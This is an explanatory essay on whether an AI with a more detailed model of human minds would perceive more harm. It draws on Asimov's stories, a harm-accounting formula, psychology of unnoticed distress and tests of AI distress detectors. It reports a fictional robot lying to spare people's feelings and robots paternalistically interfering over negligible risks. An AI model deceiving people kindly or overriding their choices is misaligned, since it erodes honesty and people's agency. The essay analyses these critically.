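# Would an AI that understood human minds in finer detail see more harm?

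## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Developers commonly instruct AI systems to avoid harming people, and sometimes to protect them from harm by other causes. A system can follow such an instruction only as far as it understands people, because it cannot respond to a kind of suffering it doesn't recognize. This suggests that an AI system much more capable than today's, with a far more detailed understanding of human psychology, might find distress, regret and missed chances that people overlook. It might then count much more harm in the same world than its designers had in mind. Isaac Asimov's 1941 science fiction story "Liar!" is based on a version of this idea.

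### Asimov's mind-reading robot

Asimov's robots obey built-in laws. Under the First Law, which takes priority over the rest, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human being ...". In "Liar!", reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), one robot leaves the assembly line able to read minds, and nobody knows why. Science textbooks bore the robot, which the staff call Herbie. It prefers romantic novels, which help it make sense of the minds it can read.

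Herbie then starts to lie. It tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she secretly loves is in love with her. It tells Peter Bogert, an ambitious mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will replace him. When Calvin's colleague mentions that he is about to marry someone else, she works out why Herbie lied. The First Law forbids harm of any kind, and a robot that reads minds knows about hurt feelings, deflated egos and ruined hopes, so Herbie has been giving each person an answer that would not hurt them.

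Calvin then uses the rule to destroy the robot. The director and Bogert want to know what went wrong during assembly, and Herbie knows. Telling them would wound their pride, since a machine would have solved what they could not, but keeping silent would also hurt them, since they want the solution. The director insists that they do want Herbie to speak, and Herbie replies that deep down they do not. Calvin keeps repeating both halves of the dilemma until the robot collapses.

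The story is close to a controlled comparison. The factory had already built thirty-three ordinary robots of the same type with the same First Law, and Herbie differs from them only in what it knows about minds. Herbie registers the pain that a true answer would cause Calvin today, but fails to foresee (or to weigh) the worse humiliation she feels when she learns the truth. A system that knows in detail what people feel now may still predict badly what they will feel later, and so can do a lot of damage while trying to help.

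### The claim as a chain

Without the fiction, the claim runs as follows:

1. A system has a duty to prevent harm to people.
2. It applies that duty to its *world model*, meaning its internal account of what exists and how it behaves, including people's minds.
3. A *harm concept*, meaning a rule that says which states or events count as harm and how much, picks out the harmful parts of that account.
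4. A more detailed world model contains more for the rule to pick out, so *perceived harm*, the amount of harm that the system reports, goes up.
5. More perceived harm gives the system more reason to intervene in people's lives.

Researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Because it captures only aspects, a world model can leave things out. A weather model omits almost everything about the atmosphere except what helps with forecasting, and a system's model of people may similarly have one entry for "upset" or fifty. The set of things and states that a world model can distinguish is its *ontology*.

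We have some reason to expect capable systems to have world models even if no one designs them in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of simple goals, with limited error, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. But the proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of that environment, and an AI system can't observe a person's feelings directly. It has to infer them from the person's words, choices and perhaps facial expressions. So the theorem doesn't show that a generally capable agent will also have a detailed and accurate model of human minds.

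### What "harm" and "through inaction" leave open

Asimov's law requires robots to avoid harming people but barely defines harm. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as thought experiments in engineering and concluded that "injury" and "harm" are especially hard to define. He also wrote that any robot that has, or develops, an awareness of human feelings would have to assess psychological as well as physical harm. Clarke quotes a character from one of Asimov's novels who complains that the law leaves out some key words, and that a robot avoids only what "to its knowledge" would injure someone. On that reading, the robot's duty grows with its knowledge, even though the law's wording stays the same.

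The words "through inaction" have a separate effect. In "Little Lost Robot", another story in the same collection, technicians sometimes have to stand for a short time in gamma radiation too weak to affect them. Ordinary robots rush in and drag them out. The robots accept that a man could stay there safely for half an hour, but he might forget to leave. They interfere because they treat a very small chance of harm as something they must prevent, which takes no insight into anyone's mind. The project's managers obtain a few robots without the inaction clause. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and would then be free to let it fall.

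The inaction clause also determines how much more a robot must do when it learns to recognise another kind of harm, such as loneliness. If its only duty is to avoid causing harm, it must take care not to make anyone lonely, which is a modest demand. If it must also prevent harm, it has a reason to act for every lonely person it can reach. The last step in the argument therefore depends on a duty to prevent harm. Asimov loosened this duty in his later novels, where, as Clarke notes, harm through action generally outweighs harm through passivity.

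Clarke adds that, under any rule of this sort, a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable, because almost everything it does carries some risk to somebody. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly, it has injured her, but no sensible designer would want the robot to hesitate.

Companies now write rules for their AI systems in ordinary language, and these differ from the First Law in ways that bear on the chain. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models lists psychological harm among the harms Claude should take into account. Anthropic also tells Claude not to tell white lies, even those people consider kind, which rules out Herbie's solution. It asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm is and whether the person consented, and to respect people's right to make risky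 choices that mainly affect themselves. OpenAI reorganised its rules in October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists harm minimisation as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, honesty, human agency and care. Under rules like these, a system could perceive much more harm and still have good reason to leave people alone.

### Three accounts of what can go badly for a person

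A concept of harm depends on some view of what makes a life go well or badly. Philosophers use *wellbeing* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits the standard division of theories of wellbeing to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who set it out in 1984.

Theories of wellbeing differ on how much harm could be hidden. For *hedonism*, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so hidden harm is bad feeling that nobody reports, such as a low mood that someone has stopped noticing. *Desire theories* hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, so they allow harm that nobody feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a machine that gives someone the experience of writing a great novel. If that person wanted to write a novel, they still haven't written one, however happy they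 are. *Objective list theories* hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them, so a contented person without friends may be badly off. A detailed model could reveal the most harm under these theories. The theories can also differ on the same case. An orphan who has grown up in a monastery could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but has no idea what those lives are like and chooses to stay. If he is content, a hedonist may find nothing wrong beyond the pleasure he is missing. Some desire theorists would ask what he would want if he were fully informed, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a true desire theory can count only desires he actually has.

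None of these theories implies that anyone should interfere. According to the same entry, a person can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all *paternalism*, the overriding or steering of someone's choice for that person's own good.

### An accounting of perceived harm

To see what more detail does to the total, it helps to write the total down. Three more terms are necessary. The *baseline* is the level of wellbeing below which a person counts as harmed. A person's *shortfall* is how far their wellbeing lies below the baseline, or zero if it does not. The *threshold* is the smallest shortfall that counts as harm at all. Perceived harm is then the sum, over people, of each shortfall that reaches the threshold. Since a system is rarely certain what state a person is in, it weights each possible state by its probability:

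H = Σᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) · c(b − v(s))

Here pᵢ(s) is the probability that person i is in state s, v(s) is the wellbeing in that state, and b is the baseline. The threshold t is above zero, and c(x) equals x if x is at least t, and zero otherwise.

A better world model can change the list of states s and the probabilities pᵢ(s) in this formula. The baseline b, the threshold t and the values v(s) belong to the harm concept. An increase in perceived harm is *better detection* if it comes from a change in the states or probabilities while the harm concept stays fixed. It is *redefinition* if it comes from someone, or the system itself, altering b, t or v.

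This example uses 100 people and a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, with the baseline at 50 and the threshold at 5. The system's model has two states, and it classifies 10 people as "in distress" (value 20) and 90 as "fine" (value 60). Each person in distress is 30 points below the baseline, so the total shortfall is 300. The table shows the effect of one change at a time.

| Change | Type of change | Perceived harm |
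|---|---|---|
| None | | 300 |
| The system finds 15 people in distress instead of 10 | Better detection | 450 |
| "Fine" splits into "content" (72 people at 65) and "quietly lonely" (18 people at 40) | Better detection | 480 |
| The same split, but with the threshold at 15 | Better detection, then redefinition | 300 |
| The value of "in distress" drops from 20 to 10 | Redefinition | 400 |
| The baseline rises from 50 to 70 | Redefinition | 1,400 |

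The numbers are invented, but they show that a change of baseline can outweigh everything else, because it gives a small shortfall to 90 people who were fine. The split has a more surprising effect. It raises the total by 180 even though the average wellbeing of those 90 people stays at 60, because the formula ignores how far the content people are above the baseline, so their extra wellbeing cannot offset the loneliness of the others. With no threshold, splitting a state while keeping its average the same can never lower the total. Some of the growth that the claim predicts therefore comes from counting only shortfalls, and it would not appear in a system that added up wellbeing on both sides of the baseline.

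When only shortfalls above a threshold count, more detail can also reduce the total. Suppose everyone in a group is modeled at 42, a shortfall of 8 each. A finer model puts half of them at 46 and half at 38. The first half's shortfall is now 4, which is under the threshold, so only the second half's shortfall of 12 counts and the group's average drops from 8 to 6. The probabilities can also move in either direction, since more detail may show that people the system had marked as distressed are fine.

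When a model splits a state into finer ones, the new states need values from somewhere. A harm concept based on a general rule, such as "weigh the pleasure against the pain", can assign a value to quiet loneliness as soon as the model distinguishes it. If the concept is just a list of named states, somebody has to add an entry. In the extreme case, called an *ontological crisis*, the new model no longer contains the things that the old goal mentioned.

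Formal work on harm keeps the same parts separate. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) starts with a causal model, which represents what leads to what, and adds a utility function that scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and a "default utility", which is the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares outcomes with those of a default action instead of a fixed level, and offers no general method for choosing that action. In both papers, the standard of comparison is an extra input that a more accurate causal model would not supply. An AI system may not keep the parts separate, since a neural network may learn its facts about people and its idea of harm from the same text, and more training could shift both.

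### What researchers can test now

The claim about superintelligence is a conjecture. No such system exists, and even if one did, people would struggle to check its findings about feelings they cannot notice in themselves. But researchers can already study several of the ideas the claim depends on.

The easiest test to set up is whether a model perceives more harm under a fixed rule when it has more information about people. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) points out that traditional programming could hardly implement a ban on harm, because the word is so ill-defined, but that a language model can work with the instruction anyway. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that does this with Asimov's laws, extended to protect humanity as a whole. The model receives the laws, a question and an answer, and must judge whether the answer violates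 any of the laws, including by inaction. A researcher could keep the wording of such a rule constant, vary how much the model learns about the people involved, and count the harms it reports. The model might still interpret the same wording differently, so the researcher would also need to check that it judges the old cases the same way.

Watching an AI's decisions is less informative about the harm it perceives than asking it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm an AI perceives in a decision as the expected loss relative to a default decision, calculated in the AI's own world model and counting only the cases where the default would have turned out better. They argue that an observer who sees only the AI's decisions and their results can at best narrow this quantity to a range. Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients and the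 default treatment cures 50%. The drug might cure everyone the default would have cured, plus another 10% of patients, in which case it harms nobody by this definition. But the figures would be the same if 40% of all patients would be cured by the default but not by the drug. An AI could prescribe the drug while believing either account.

The chain also assumes that a substantial amount of distress goes unnoticed, both by the person in distress and by everyone around them. Researchers can examine this assumption without any AI.

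## What people miss in their own minds and in other people's

People hide distress from each other, and sometimes they fail to notice or understand their own. *Subtle distress* is a bad feeling that is too mild, brief or poorly noticed for the person or anyone else to report. Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge one another's feelings, both overestimating and underestimating them. The evidence that people misjudge their own present feelings is weaker, and the dispute about whether they do is partly philosophical.

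### Other people's bad days

Jordan and colleagues (2011), in *Misery has more company than people think*, ran four studies on how often people think others feel bad. Participants first reported that they kept their negative emotions more private than their positive ones. Participants also underestimated how many of their peers had common negative experiences, but not how many had positive ones. Even with people they knew well, they underestimated negative emotions and overestimated positive emotions.

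Parents may do the same with their children. According to the British Psychological Society, Lagattuta and her colleagues found that parents rated their children's negative emotion lower, and their positive emotion higher, than the children did. The researchers think it highly unlikely that the children had the distorted view. Children who were just answering cautiously would not have given higher ratings than their parents for negative emotion but lower ratings for positive emotion.

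People tend to underestimate how common other people's emotions are but overestimate how intense they are. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025) reports both errors among participants in a preregistered replication of two of Jordan's studies.

*Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies of how people judge the intensity of others' emotions. In one, 201 Americans read short accounts of real events and rated the writers' emotions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of negative emotions were on average 0.40 points higher than the writers' own. More than a thousand Israelis who watched videos of people telling personal stories also overestimated negative emotions, as did strangers who had just talked online. The bias was much smaller between romantic partners. New parents who rated each other every evening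 for three weeks overestimated negative emotions only slightly, and in a second sample of couples the difference was not statistically significant.

The two errors are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. In most of Genzer's studies, someone has just described an experience, so the observer knows there is something to rate. Jordan's participants had to guess at experiences that people mostly keep to themselves.

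For perceived harm, the errors pull against each other. Suppose observers believe that 10 people in 100 are distressed, each 30 points below the baseline, when in fact 15 are distressed, each by 20 points. Both pictures give a total of 300. A system that corrected only the first error would report 450, and one that corrected only the second would report 200. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two errors on a common scale.)

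People can also be too gloomy about others in general. In *Happier Than Thou?*, Ong, Goodman and Zaki (2018) asked people to attribute emotions to themselves and to others after simple gambles. On average, they judged their own reactions to be more positive. Big Think's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* similarly attributes our poor guesses about others' happiness to a tendency to be positive about ourselves and negative about people we don't know. So a system with a more accurate picture of other people would not necessarily find them unhappier than we assume, though it would probably find more of the particular bad experiences that people don't talk about.

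### What later summaries lose

People miss some feelings because nobody records them at the time. Researchers can catch these feelings through *experience sampling*, in which they contact people at random moments and ask what they are doing and how they feel. Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, did this through an iPhone app with 2,250 adults, who rated their feelings from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). In 46.9% of samples, people were thinking about something other than what they were doing. Those thoughts were unpleasant 26.5% of the time, and people then felt 23.9 points worse than when they were thinking about their current activity.

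Together, these figures imply that people were thinking about something unpleasant at about one in eight sampled moments. Someone who knew only what people were doing would have missed most of these moments. Activity explained 4.6% of the moment-to-moment variation in a person's happiness, while mind wandering explained 10.8%.

A record like this can also show harm that an average hides. Those unpleasant thoughts lower the daily average by only about 3 points. If the person is otherwise exactly at the baseline, that drop is too small to count as harm under the 5-point threshold from the earlier example. But the moment-by-moment record shows a shortfall of about 24 points one time in eight.

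Researchers who have tested how people remember their distress over a week have mostly found that people overestimate it. Killingsworth and Gilbert did not test this. Urban, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, had 1,657 American adults report every day for eight days how much of the time they had felt each of 27 emotions. On the last day, the participants also rated the past week as a whole. They overestimated only their negative emotions, anger most of all. The 158 people with a recent history of depression overestimated them the most.

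Psychologists call this difference the *memory-experience gap*, and according to *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* it seems to be larger for negative feelings than for positive ones. However, *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* lists some studies that found a gap only for positive feelings and others that found none. The same review also questions the comparison. Participants usually give a general rating of how sad they were last week, and researchers compare it with the average of their momentary ratings. Someone could reasonably answer the general question by thinking of the worst evening, so part of the gap may come from asking two different questions.

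People do lose detail when they look back, though. In *Misremembering Solitude*, people remembered less irritation and tiredness from their time alone than they had reported at the time, but more loneliness. In *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, momentary ratings accounted for only about 3% (for fear) to 10% (for happiness) of the variation in each person's evening ratings, and people who were tired in the evening gave higher ratings for negative emotions. A system that switched from weekly questionnaires to momentary data would therefore often find different distress, and might find less overall.

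### Feelings without a name

Some people struggle to identify their own feelings. The psychiatric term for this is *alexithymia*, which means having no words for emotions. According to *Improvement of alexithymia in patients treated in mental health services*, it has three parts: difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them to others, and a habit of paying attention to external things instead of one's own emotions.

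Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. *Isolating unique variance in mental health outcomes attributable to personality variables* explains that people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, and that a total of 61 or more traditionally signifies alexithymia. One statement reads "I have feelings that I cannot quite identify". People can agree with this only if they have noticed the feelings, so the questionnaire may work least well for those who notice their feelings least.

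Suppose a lonely man with alexithymia tells his doctor that he is tired. A system that recognises his loneliness reclassifies the bad feeling he already reported rather than finding an additional one. The total harm it counts rises only if loneliness counts as worse than tiredness under the harm concept. The correction could still matter a great deal to him, because more sleep won't help.

### Can someone be wrong about a feeling they have now?

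Few people deny that memory distorts past feelings, but it is more controversial to claim that people can be wrong about what they feel now. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that they can. He disagrees with Descartes, who held that we can doubt almost everything about the outside world but still know the basic features of our current experience. Schwitzgebel accepts that some judgments about one's own mind, such as "I am thinking", cannot be wrong, but only in the trivial sense that making the judgment makes it true. This doesn't apply to "I am calm", because a person can think it while tense.

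In *Do we know how happy we are?*, the philosopher Daniel Haybron raises a similar doubt about happiness. He argues that people are prone to "affective ignorance", meaning errors about their present and past feelings. His main example is moods, which he thinks can greatly affect the quality of someone's experience even when that person is unable to detect them. Someone might be slightly anxious for months and recognise it only when the anxiety lifts. Haybron concludes that we should take the possibility of widespread, serious error very seriously, but he does not show that such error is common.

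Some psychologists take "happy" to mean whatever people report when asked, so by definition nobody can be wrong about their own happiness. Skidelsky (2014) rejects that position and points to three features of happiness that leave room for error. It consists partly in tendencies, which people may not have noticed in themselves. It is about something, and people can misjudge what their feelings are about. It also shows in public behaviour, where others may see it first. Skidelsky still thinks the weaker claim that people are generally reliable judges of their own happiness is probably right. But he adds that this creates a difficulty for happiness surveys, because nobody can call the reports reliable without some other measure of happiness to check them against.

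Anyone who calls the reports unreliable faces the same difficulty. One possible check is to ask people's friends, and Big Think notes that friends' ratings of a person's happiness correlate with that person's own. This supports the modest defence, although the ratings would still correlate if everyone under-reported their distress by the same amount.

Genzer and colleagues treated people's reports of their own emotions as the truth, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether observers overestimate distress or people under-report it, perhaps to seem strong. If under-reporting were the whole explanation, the extra distress that observers saw would be real. The researchers doubt that it is, because people sometimes exaggerate their negative emotions too, and the same discrepancy appeared across different settings and cultures. An AI system that rated people's distress higher than they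 did would be in the same position as those observers, and making the model larger would not settle who was right.

### Whether distress can exist unfelt

People can have an experience without noticing it. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* gives the example of reading. Most readers have suddenly realised that their mind has wandered and that they have no idea what they just read. They were conscious of their thoughts the whole time but hadn't noticed that their mind was wandering. Haybron's undetected moods could work in the same way. They make experience worse, so having them feels like something, even though the person hasn't noticed the feeling.

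An emotion that nobody feels would be much stranger. The same paper cites work by Winkielman and Berridge (2004) as possible evidence for one. Their work suggests that the brain may respond to something as good or bad, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to see, without any conscious pleasure or displeasure. This is hard to establish, because a person who reports no feeling may have had a faint one and missed it. And if there was no feeling, it is unclear why the response would be bad for the person.

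Philosophers have mostly argued about this using pain. The standard view is that pain has to be felt. Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that "Pain, when it is not felt, has no existence", and Fred Dretske compared unfelt pains to invisible rainbows. On Dretske's view, someone too distracted to notice a headache has no headache while distracted. But David Armstrong argued that if a pain and the awareness of it are distinct, the pain must be able to occur without the awareness. William Lycan suspects that the two sides are using "pain" in different senses. The word sometimes means the mind's representation of damage, which can go unnoticed, and sometimes the conscious feeling, which can't.

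*Unfelt pain* (Reuter and Sytsma, 2018) reports 17 studies, with more than 1,600 native English speakers, that tested whether common sense supports the standard view, as its defenders often claim. One group of 31 people read about badly injured patients who become absorbed in a film or a conversation and later report that they were not aware of any pain. About 90% answered that the patients still had the pain and were just not feeling it. In another scenario, a factory worker with a burned hand takes a painkiller and feels nothing when the doctor presses on the burn. Across three wordings, between 62.5% and 70.5% of participants said that there was still a pain in her hand. For soldiers who notice their wounds only after a battle, the figure was 70.2%.

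These results weaken the appeal to common sense, but they don't show that unfelt pain is bad for anyone. Reuter and Sytsma tentatively suggest that most people think of pain as a condition of the injured body part. If so, the participants may have meant that something was still wrong with the hand, and they could still have believed that the painkiller had spared the worker any suffering. Other experiments suggest that people use "pain" for the bodily condition in some contexts and for the experience in others. The bodily reading is also hard to extend to loneliness or regret, which have no injured body part.

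### Four cases, and which theories count them

"Distress that nobody notices" can therefore mean several things, and theories of wellbeing treat them differently.

| Case | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt but not reported | Counts | Counts if the person wants not to feel it | Counts if suffering is on the list of bad things |
| Felt but forgotten | Counts | Counts if desires held at the time still matter | Counts on the same condition |
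| Felt but misnamed | Counts, whatever the person calls it | Counts if the person wants not to feel it | Counts on the same condition, and poor self-knowledge may count separately |
| Not felt at all | Does not count, if pain must be felt | Counts only if it frustrates some desire | Counts only if the condition itself is on the list |

The first row covers both people who conceal a feeling and people who haven't noticed they have one. Hedonism treats both cases alike. Unnoticed feelings are harder for desire theories to account for, because it is odd to say that someone wants a feeling to stop when they don't know they have it. A desire theorist can reply that most people generally want not to feel bad, and that a low mood frustrates this desire whether or not they notice the mood.

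Forgotten distress is a problem mainly for a desire theory based only on what the person wants now. Someone who no longer remembers a miserable afternoon may have no present wish about it. A hedonist would say the afternoon was just as bad as if the person remembered every minute, although forgetting it can prevent further distress.

Haybron's account of happiness gives unfelt states a larger role than hedonism does. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (2022), he holds that being happy is in large part a matter of dispositions, such as a tendency towards relaxed or cheerful moods. The reviewer of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it obvious, once pointed out, that happiness involves more than conscious emotional states. On Haybron's account, a person who feels fine today but now gets upset more easily is less happy than before. Whether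 that is also a harm depends on how much this kind of happiness matters to wellbeing. A hedonist could count this tendency to get upset only as a risk of bad feelings later.

When a psychologist or an AI system claims to have found hidden distress, the way to check the claim also depends on the case. People who are concealing a feeling may admit it in an anonymous survey. A record made at the time can show what someone has forgotten, and a person who has misnamed a feeling may recognise a better description. An unnoticed mood is harder to confirm, but the person may notice it if they pay attention, or when it ends. If the distress was never felt, no honest report of experience could confirm it.

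## How well AI systems detect distress today

AI systems already encounter distress that nobody else knows about. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Systems have more trouble recognizing feelings that a person, unlike Rottenberg, hasn't put into words, and researchers have more trouble checking whether the system identified them correctly.

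### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. These groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people.

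To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each problem and asked outside experts to review its definitions. An automated system then flagged conversations. OpenAI describes the results as an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods. A taxonomy is a kind of written harm concept, so a higher figure next year could mean more distress, better detection or a broader definition. OpenAI acknowledges that the system flags some conversations wrongly, but did not publish how often this happens or how many cases the system misses.

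OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable. This figure does not measure how often they would agree that a user was in distress.

Since then, OpenAI has mostly published results about how ChatGPT responds. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In internal tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, the notes raised the rate of safe responses by 39%. The update contains no false-alarm rates or new prevalence estimates. NPR (2026) was still relying on the 2025 data when it reported in September that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

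An outside test of ChatGPT found both missed cases and false alarms. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource for 74% of the 201. It also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the psychiatrists thought needed one. This is only indirect evidence about detection, because a system can recognise distress and still not mention a hotline.

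The same testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts, and the parents linked to those accounts received no alerts. OpenAI told The Indian Express that most of this testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough.

### Why most alarms about rare conditions are wrong

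OpenAI compares detecting distress to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of affected people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Suppose a detector scores 95% on both and scans a million people.

| | Condition affects 0.15% | Condition affects 20% |
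|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,500 | 200,000 |
| Correct alarms | 1,425 | 190,000 |
| False alarms | 49,925 | 40,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2.8% | 82.6% |

In general, if the condition affects a share π of people, and the detector has sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of correct alarms is:

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The detector performs equally well in both columns. Most of its alarms about the rare condition are false because almost no one it scans has that condition.

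A system that treated every alarm as a case would conclude that 5.1% of people have the rare condition, which is 34 times too many. It would perceive much more harm even though actual harm had not increased. A system that weighted each of those alarms by its correct probability, only 2.8%, would avoid this mistake.

An analyst could also correct the raw count by allowing for the expected false alarms, but would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. In the example, 5.135% of people set off an alarm. Using the correct false-alarm rate of 5% gives the true prevalence of 0.15%, but using 5.1% lowers the estimate to 0.04%. This fits OpenAI's warning that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers.

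If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the system's specificity must be far higher than 95%, because at 95% it would have flagged about 5% of users. But even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds of a 0.15% total would be false alarms.

A second check can make alarms more reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user may be at serious risk of self-harm. After the software flags a possible risk, trained staff review the situation before any alert goes out. If the reviewers were also 95% accurate in both directions, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, the share of correct alarms in the example would rise from 2.8% to 35%. The real improvement may be smaller, since a joke or a line of fiction could mislead both. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may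 not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

### Depression in ordinary conversation

Alarms about common problems look much more reliable. At a prevalence of 20%, the detector in the example would be right in five alarms out of six. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect that share of young people, although the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

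In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to estimate people's scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms. Scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual clinical cutoff. The researchers used data from 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before they first used Ash, a mental health chatbot. The model estimated each person's score from their first week of conversation with Ash, and the researchers tested it on 422 people whose data was not used in training.

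The estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the real scores and an average error of about 4 points. Earlier models based on Facebook posts or text messages reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.39. Those posts and messages often contain little about symptoms, whereas people use Ash to talk about how they feel.

The model flagged 92% of the people at or above the cutoff and correctly cleared 64% of those below it. Of the people it flagged, 91% were at or above the cutoff. That figure is high partly because about 80% of the test group reached the cutoff, so flagging everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 20% of people reached the cutoff, only 39% of the flags would be correct.

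The model was least accurate at the two ends of the scale. By their own answers, 29 of the 422 people had minimal symptoms and 127 had severe symptoms, but the model put only 2 people in the minimal group and 84 in the severe group. It had been trained mainly on people with high scores, and its estimates were skewed towards the middle. A system with this bias would find depression in almost everyone and underestimate it in the people who were worst off. Perceived harm could then go up or down, depending on how many people of each kind the system assessed.

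Tieleman and colleagues all work for the company that makes Ash, and that company has a commercial interest in such monitoring. The model may also do worse in other settings. According to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), models trained on Reddit posts often perform poorly on Twitter or in clinical interviews. Tieleman and colleagues mention a model trained on Facebook posts by White participants. Its predictions correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants.

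### Recognising an emotion and knowing a person

Language models do very well on standard tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the tests' original studies, many of them students, averaged 56%. Two of the tests involve identifying what somebody feels, and the other three involve judging how best to handle a feeling.

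In one test question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so the correct answer is determined only by the answer key, which the test's designers based on a theory of which situations cause which emotions. The key can also be too strict. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI (2025)* describes a study in which human raters found some of a model's "wrong" answers reasonable.

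A question like this has the same correct answer whoever is asking, so stored information about the user shouldn't change a model's answer. *The Personalization Trap (2025)* uses such questions to study how that information does change it. Information about a real employee often should affect the answer, because someone who had hoped to learn from the supervisor, or who now has to do the supervisor's work, may not be relieved at all.

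Models also do worse on harder tests. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote 480 test items and gave them to nine models from 2025. In English, GPT-5 identified 60% of the apparent emotions but only 32% of the hidden ones, and no model identified more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior one has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt hurt, but the answer key listed dissatisfied. Most also overrated the severity of a crisis when the signals conflicted. Several rated someone as being at raised risk who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. Newer models may do better, but these mistakes would make a system see more suffering than there is.

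*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five language models and a group of human readers identified the emotions expressed in 729 social media posts. The 123 people who wrote the posts had marked the emotions they expressed, choosing from a list of 27 or "neutral". On average across the labels, the models identified 50% of what the writers had marked. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer identified 29%, and other readers 24%.

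But when a model named an emotion, it was right 38% of the time, the same as a human reader of similar background. The models did better overall because they named more emotions, including many that the authors had not marked. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' use of a majority vote to combine answers. This drops emotions that only a few readers notice, and the models generally agreed with each other more than the people did.

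Li and colleagues also gave the models each writer's demographic background, which improved the results only slightly. Age, gender and race are very little to know about a person, so this is weak evidence about what a system could do with years of someone's messages.

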